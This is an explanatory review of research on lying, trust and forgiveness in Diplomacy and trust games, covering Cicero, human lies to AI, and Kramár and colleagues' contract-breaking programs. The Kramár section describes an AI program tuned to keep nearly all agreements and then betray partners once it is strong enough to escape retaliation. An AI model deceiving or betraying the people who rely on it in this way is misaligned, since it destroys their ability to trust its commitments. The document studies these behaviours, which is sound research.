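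Researchers could measure these effects by adapting the method of Gu and colleagues, who randomly changed the type of advice each turn so that the same player sometimes had help and sometimes did not. A lie detector would replace the adviser, and senders would label their own lies while receivers marked their suspicions, as in the earlier studies. Researchers could then compare hit rates and false-alarm rates between turns with and without warnings, and separately count the lies that the detector did not flag. They would also need to know what orders players had planned before a warning appeared, to see whether players acted on warnings they appeared to reject.

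## What suspected and discovered lies do to alliances and later play

A lie about a move in Diplomacy only has to work until the players submit their orders. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues write that deception must go undetected to succeed, and that a player who fails to recognise it may lose supply centres and even the game. After the orders are revealed, the liar may still need help from the victim, who has to decide whether to give it.

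Suppose Germany promises England that it will sail to Sweden, but plans to attack Norway. England's reaction could differ as follows:

| | Next orders | Next messages | Choice of ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| England believes the lie | Sends its North Sea fleet to Belgium | Keeps telling Germany its plans | Stays with Germany |
| England suspects the lie | Keeps the fleet back to guard Norway | Questions Germany, or asks Russia what Germany has been saying | May approach Russia |
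| The orders expose the lie | Tries to retake Norway | Doubts Germany's excuse, even if it is true | May join Germany's enemies, or stay because it needs Germany |

Because the orders are public but the promise was private, France can see that Germany attacked Norway without knowing that Germany had promised England not to. Germany's reputation with the other players suffers only if England tells them about the promise and they believe England.

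### What happened in four games

Peskov and colleagues describe the game in which Italy told the most successful lies. In 1901, Turkey believed Italy's assurance of non-aggression while Italy was planning with Austria to carve Turkey up. Italy had been slow to write and blamed a rough day at work. Turkey did not fall for Italy's later lies, but by then Italy had the advantage of striking first.

England made a more damaging mistake when it believed Italy's offer of a long-term alliance against France. The offer mixed several small truths with one big lie, and the plan removed the greatest threat to Italy. Italy then persuaded England to attack its long-time ally, Germany, by warning that England would soon have nowhere left to expand. England accepted Italy's help and expected something in return, but Italy attacked England. Believing Italy had led England to change its orders and give up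 an ally it would later need.

That betrayal was obvious, yet a year later Italy's remaining rivals all believed Italy when it falsely agreed to a draw. Italy used the opportunity to eliminate Austria. The others may have accepted another promise from Italy because a draw would have suited them.

Italy may also have been a victim. The paper prints an appeal for a draw, apparently written by Italy during this game. The sender complains that Russia and England talked it into attacking its ally of seven years, Russia by offering support and England by offering to help it win alone, and that both then turned on it. Italy shared the winner's prize with the other survivors after ten game years and collected the bonus for the most successful lies.

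Germany, the novice who marked nearly all of Italy's lies as true, eventually acted on its doubts. It complained that Italy had agreed to warn it of unexpected moves but had not done so. Italy replied that it had a reputation for sincerity, and labelled that message a lie. Germany labelled the message true, but then attacked Italy.

Earlier in the same game, Germany had reacted differently to England. After a hostile English move, Germany called England "a serpentine jackal-spawn", but Italy advised it not to cut ties. Some turns later, Germany reported that it and England were "really on the same page" about attacking France. Germany was losing territory and had few other potential partners, so it may have worked with England without forgiving it.

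In another game, Russia broke two promises in a row. The other players took its excuses and apologies for lies, and Russia soon collapsed. Peskov and colleagues do not say whether Russia meant the promises when it made them, so it may have changed its plans later. If some of the apologies were sincere, the broken promises had made true messages hard to believe.

In a third game, Germany won Austria's trust with an invented story about attending scout camp in Maine, which no set of orders could have exposed as false. Austria's honest attempt to win Germany over backfired so badly that Austria was eliminated. In a fourth game, England, France and Russia all gave Germany false assurances and then attacked it at the same time.

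These histories can't be used to estimate how lying affects a player's results, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and each has other explanations. They describe the Russia that collapsed as ambitious, so its neighbours might have attacked it even if it had kept its word. Italy, in its own summary, gave much of the credit to Austria's loyalty and generosity. Players can also lose a potential ally without lying. The Russian player in Italy's game avoided working with Italy because Italy's first messages seemed "erratic and aggressive".

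To estimate an effect, researchers would need to compare positions in which the receiver believed a lie with similar positions in which the receiver doubted one. The study's bot recorded the state of each game along with the messages, so a rough comparison is possible, though twelve games may contain few similar positions.

### Why a second broken promise can matter more

Some of Russia's trouble would make sense even if its neighbours were perfectly calm. In the earlier example, England was 80% sure that Germany was sincere ($s$), and thought it would keep a sincere promise 70% of the time ($k_1$) and an insincere one 20% of the time ($k_0$). After one broken promise, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of sincerity:

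$$s' = \frac{s(1-k_1)}{s(1-k_1) + (1-s)(1-k_0)}$$

If Germany's sincerity stays the same from one promise to the next, England's estimates fall like this:

| Promises Germany has broken | Chance that Germany is sincere | Chance that it keeps the next promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% |
| One | 60% | 50% |
| Two | 36% | 38% |

If England stands to gain one centre by trusting Germany and to lose one through a betrayal, it should rely on promises that are more than 50% likely to be kept. The first broken promise lowers that likelihood to about 50%, and the second lowers it further, so England should no longer rely on Germany. An apology doesn't help if an insincere Germany would be as likely to send one as a sincere Germany.

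A player's sincerity often changes during a game of Diplomacy. A player who lied when an attack was profitable may be sincere once a common enemy appears, and the earlier lie is then a weaker guide to whether the next promise is sincere. This could explain why Germany worked with England again.

### Human lies to Cicero

In the games with Cicero, players often suspected it and labelled 5.3% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other. The games don't show how these suspicions affected the players' behaviour.

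Wongkamjan and colleagues report a wider gap, 3.7% against 0.6%, because they divide both counts of lies (273 and 45) by all 7,395 messages that humans sent. That makes people look six times as likely to lie to Cicero, but they also sent it more than twice as many messages. (The 5,151 messages to Cicero and 2,276 to humans add up to 32 more than the stated total, too few to affect the result.)

As a second check, lies can be counted per opponent. A person faced five copies of Cicero and one human in a game with two people, four and two in a game with three, and three of each in a game with four. Over all 24 games, players faced about twice as many copies of Cicero as humans. Whatever the exact mix of games, they told about one lie for each copy of Cicero and about one for every three human opponents. They also sent each copy of Cicero at least as many messages as they sent each human, so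 they did not respond to their doubts by refusing to talk. Some of these messages were presumably replies, since Cicero wrote a great deal.

Wongkamjan and colleagues' explanation is that players thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. This is plausible, since a player who expects no revenge has less reason to be honest, but the published survey results include no question about grudges. If players thought they could betray Cicero without consequences, they should have broken more promises to it than to each other, yet the detector found broken commitments in 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the detector misses lies about alliances, so this finding counts against a simple version of the explanation without disproving it.

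In the university's news article about the study, Lee reports that people lied more to Cicero once they recognised it as an AI. The paper gives no figures for how often they did so before and after recognising it, though the players' recorded guesses would allow the comparison.

Players may have lied to Cicero because they tended to lie to whoever was winning, but they may also have been retaliating for messages they thought were false. They may also have felt less guilty about lying to it, since earlier research cited in *Playing Against the Machine* found that people feel less guilt about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person.

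The timing of the lies could help separate these reasons. A grudge hurts a liar most when many turns remain, and these games usually ended after fourteen movement turns. If fear of grudges kept players honest with each other, they should have lied to humans more towards the end, but lied to Cicero often from the start. If players were lying to whoever was leading, they should have lied to each copy of Cicero more when it held more supply centres, and they should also have lied more to strong human players.

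### Persuasion and joint planning

People also changed their plans less often for Cicero. Because players entered their intended moves before each round of talks, Wongkamjan and colleagues could check whether a message had changed them. If $a$ is a move that one player suggests, and $A_{\text{intent}}$ and $A_{\text{final}}$ are the other player's orders before and after the talks, then

$$\text{Per} = 1 \text{ if } a \in A_{\text{final}} \text{ and } a \notin A_{\text{intent}}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

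If Germany means to sail to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany then goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. On a sample that experts checked, the program that looks for such cases had a precision of 81% and a hit rate of 72%, so it is more reliable than the detector of broken commitments. Humans and Cicero both attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages, with these success rates:

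| Sender | Human receiver | Cicero as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero's suggestions therefore succeeded with people about half as often as other people's did. Players may have ignored its suggestions because they thought it was lying, but several other explanations are at least as good.

Cicero's success rate at persuasion may be low partly because it selects its requests from moves that the recipient already seems likely to make. If Cicero asks England to support a move that England had already planned to support, England complies, but Cicero has not persuaded it of anything. The paper does not say whether it counts such requests as attempts. If it does, they would lower the success rate.

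People also had good reason not to help an opponent who usually won, even if they believed its messages. Some of Cicero's messages made little sense, and a player can't act on a suggestion that doesn't fit the map. The low rates for Cicero as a receiver don't help choose between these explanations. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee that Cicero "doesn't significantly react" to what other players say, so its responses are a poor guide to which suggestions were good.

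The survey points in the same direction as the persuasion rates, but less clearly. Its 42 responses include these:

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players communicated transparently | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| AI players communicated transparently | 7 | 19 | 16 |
| I was able to make plans with other players | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| I was able to make plans with the AIs | 12 | 8 | 22 |

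Nearly as many players said they could plan with the AIs as with "other players", a phrase that some may have taken to include the AIs. The main difference was that more said they could not plan with the AIs. Players might have found planning with Cicero hard because they distrusted it, or because it kept changing its plans and barely responded to theirs. They might also have come to distrust it because the planning went badly.

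None of this shows that suspicion caused the difference, because the study did not vary suspicion while keeping Cicero's messages and position the same. The published results also don't show whether players rejected suggestions they had marked as lies more often than those they had marked as true. That comparison would be useful, though a bad suggestion could lead a player both to mark it as a lie and to reject it.

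Distrust may also have done Cicero little harm. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could communicate. The three wrote normally in some games, exchanged only information about moves in others, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. Even the most useful kind of communication gained them only about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, which could easily be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. People might hurt Cicero more than its copies do, for instance by uniting against it, but a player that can win without being persuasive has less to lose from a bad reputation.

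### Programs that punish broken agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) ran thousands of Diplomacy games among programs to find out what happens when players always respond to a broken promise, and reported the results in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*. The programs negotiated by agreeing on contracts about the next turn, not by writing English. A contract committed them either to keep peace with each other or to carry out exact moves. Each program estimated a contract's value by simulating what might happen under it.

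Programs that could make contracts and always kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that couldn't communicate. But other programs could easily exploit them. A program that agreed to a contract and then chose its best move, assuming its partner would keep the contract, won two to three times as often as the programs that always kept theirs.

The researchers then gave the honest programs two ways of responding once a partner broke a contract. Some ignored the offender's proposals for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the offender's advantage and in some line-ups removed it. Others punished the offender by choosing orders that maximised

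$$V_i - \alpha V_j,$$

where $V_i$ is the program's own estimated chance of winning, $V_j$ is the offender's, and $\alpha$ is the weight it puts on punishment, which the researchers set to 1. Suppose one set of orders gives the program a 20% chance of winning and the offender 30%, while another gives them 18% and 22%. An ordinary program would choose the first. A punishing program scores the first at −10 and the second at −4, so it gives up two points of its own to cost the offender eight. When punishers made up most of the table, they won more often than the contract-breakers.

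Kramár and colleagues also tuned a contract-breaker to play against six punishers. It kept its contracts until breaking one offered a large enough gain and the others had become too weak to retaliate effectively. The best version honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts. With peace contracts, it broke a contract on turn 82 on average, in games averaging 101 turns, and won 53% of the games in which it did so. An average player would be expected to win one in seven, but the contract-breaker waited until it was in a strong position, so the betrayal doesn't account for the whole difference. Over all games, it won only 1% to 2% more often than the punishers.

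The threat of punishment thus kept this program honest for most of the game but did not make it safe to trust. An opponent who judged it by its record would have had almost no reason to doubt it just before the important betrayal. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players sometimes behave this way too. If the appeal for a draw is accurate, Italy's seven-year alliance with Austria ended this way.

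Human players would find it harder to punish so consistently. Each agreement was exact, and the programs could detect when a partner broke one. They did not have to interpret a vague "Sure", weigh an apology, or decide whether a neighbour's story about a broken promise was true. They punished a partner only after a breach, and continued until the game ended. Punishing also hurts the punisher's own position when many players break agreements, and the researchers found that programs free to adapt might stop doing it.

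### Choosing between people and AI repeatedly

People may become more or less willing to work with an AI as they gain experience, depending partly on how it behaves. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in three experiments with 975 people. Each group had five human "selectors" and ten "candidates". In the mixed groups, five candidates were people and five were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

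In each round, a selector had 10 points and met two randomly chosen candidates. The selector sent both the same question, read their replies, and either kept the points or gave them to one candidate. The game tripled any points given, and the candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Many selectors asked how much the candidates would return. In groups without bots, candidates made a promise in about 60% of their replies but often broke it, especially in later rounds. Selectors believed the promises at first, then learned to expect less.

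In the first experiment's mixed groups, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. Bots also kept their promises more reliably and wrote replies more than twice as long. But when the bots weren't identified, selectors chose them 41% of the time and humans 45%. Selectors expected similar returns from both, apparently because they attributed people's meanness to bots and bots' generosity to people.

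In the second experiment, some groups saw an icon that showed whether each candidate was a person or a bot. The selectors in these groups changed their preference over ten rounds:

| | Chose a human | Chose a bot | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 53% | 36% | about 11% |
| Second half of the game | 39% | 54% | about 7% |

Selectors preferred humans early on even though they didn't expect bots to return less. In the first two rounds, they expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans, a difference that could be chance. They later came to believe that bots would return what they promised and that humans would return less. This reversal appeared again over 18 rounds in the third experiment.

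The game matched players anonymously and at random, so selectors could not take revenge on particular candidates and learned about people and bots as groups. Similarly, a Diplomacy player who sees one copy of Cicero break a promise could come to distrust every opponent that seems to be a program. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, since their bots were generous and reliable.

The reversal contrasts with the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, where players labelled as AI earned less and the gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. Those players were actually people, who had no reason to behave better than anyone else. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the bots were clearly better partners, and selectors saw the candidates' returns at the end of every round. Cicero's opponents could see its moves, but this evidence was less helpful because a kept promise gave them little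 reason to prefer an ally who was beating them.

### Forgiveness after an AI breaks a promise

There is much less evidence about whether people forgive an AI that lets them down. The closest evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Playing Against the Machine*, where the AI partner was GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Two players who cooperated earned 30 points each, and two who betrayed each other earned 17 each. If only one betrayed the other, the betrayer earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing.

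A player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner can expect $30/(1-0.8) = 150$ points. The value of a single betrayal depends on the response:

| Partner's response to one betrayal | Betrayer's expected total |
|---|---|
| Carries on cooperating | $37 + 0.8 \times 150 = 157$ |
| Retaliates once, then cooperates again | $37 + 0.8 \times 0 + 0.64 \times 150 = 133$ |
| Never cooperates again | $37 + 0.8 \times 85 = 105$ |

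In the second row the betrayer accepts the retaliation and goes back to cooperating. Betrayal pays only if the partner lets it pass.

When players could chat before every round, the researchers estimated that 40% of people facing the AI cooperated whatever happened, compared with 15% of those facing a human. GPT-5.2 rarely betrayed anyone first, so its partners usually had nothing to forgive, and the estimate doesn't show that they would forgive an AI for everything. Players who had threatened to punish a betrayal did so only about half the time when their partner betrayed them, so what people say they will do is not a reliable guide either.

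After a betrayal, the AI punished its partner for longer than people did. Anyone who lies to a newer AI because they expect no lasting retaliation could be making a mistake, at least within a single game.

A direct test would need an AI that sometimes breaks its promises. Researchers could adapt the game that Jiang and colleagues used, keep the same partners together for many rounds, and have some partners return less than they promised in a randomly chosen round. Half the players would see their partner labelled as a person and half as an AI, with the same messages and returns. Researchers could measure forgiveness by the share of players who invest again after one round, two rounds and so on. Offering each player a second, unfamiliar AI partner would show whether they blamed only the partner that broke its promise or had stopped trusting AIs in general.
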